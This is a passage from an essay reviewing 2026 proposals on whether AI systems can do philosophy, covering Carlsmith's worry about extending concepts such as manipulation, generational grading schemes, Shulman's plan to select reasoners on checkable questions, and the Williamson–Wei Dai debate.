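These difficulties bear on several recent proposals. In a January 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues that AI systems will have to apply human concepts to situations unlike any that people have faced. His main example is manipulation. A system that can predict exactly how someone will react to each wording of a question may be unable to check whether it is manipulating them by asking them, because its wording would determine their answer. He therefore wants systems that do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind people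 would endorse on reflection.

Carlsmith expects that advanced systems will be capable of this, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. He suggests training them on good examples of people extending a concept in practice, and running experiments on how they revise their own views when given the chance to reflect. If some philosophical answers depend on what people are like, as he suspects, agreement among AI systems wouldn't be enough, because they could all extend "manipulation" in a way that people would reject.

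The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about finding correct answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organization Forethought, he gives roughly 60% odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Under one plan in the post, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on their conclusions, until the systems are somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan works only if each generation can recognize philosophy better than its own. Any bias the philosophers pass on could also survive through every later generation.

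The post describes another plan, from the AI researcher Carl Shulman, as arguably the most promising. Developers would build several very capable systems that reason in different ways. For example, one might give more weight to intuitions and another to simplicity. The developers would see which system did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust its answers in philosophy. This could supply the principled rate for trading fit against simplicity that Weinberg said philosophers lack.

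Still, Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about others, and that ethics may require the right intuitions to begin with. The first worry resembles the problem with analyses that survive counterexamples. Suppose two systems reason identically about mathematics and physics, but one trusts verdicts on strange imaginary cases and the other doesn't. They will get the same score on every checkable question but may disagree about whether Smith knows. Adding old disputes about concepts, such as the one over calculation, to the test might help tell the two systems apart, but few of those disputes have ended in agreement.

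Whether methods from other subjects carry over to philosophy depends partly on how different philosophy is from those subjects. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, describes Williamson's view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. On this view, it also advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than depending on rare visionaries. If so, the post argues, AI systems that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once.

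The post contrasts this with Wei Dai's doubt, from 2023, that the same AI techniques would work for both science and philosophy. Wei Dai thought it would be suspicious if they did, because we understand how science makes progress much better than how philosophy does, and the methods don't look much alike. Wei Dai made the doubt more specific in 2024, in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* Image generators at the time often drew hands with too many fingers, but anyone can recognize a bad hand, developers can always take more photographs, and the anatomy is well understood. In philosophy, good examples are scarce and slow to produce, nobody has a good explicit account of the principles, and success is hard to recognize. Image generators have since become much better at hands, which fits the argument, because developers had advantages with hands that are missing in philosophy.

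The April post leans tentatively toward Wei Dai's view. For grading, that seems the better assumption. Even if Williamson is right that philosophers use much the same methods as other researchers, a grader still has to recognize when those methods have succeeded. Gödel could recognize this for Turing's analysis of calculation, but nobody has turned his judgment into a rule that would work for an analysis of knowledge.
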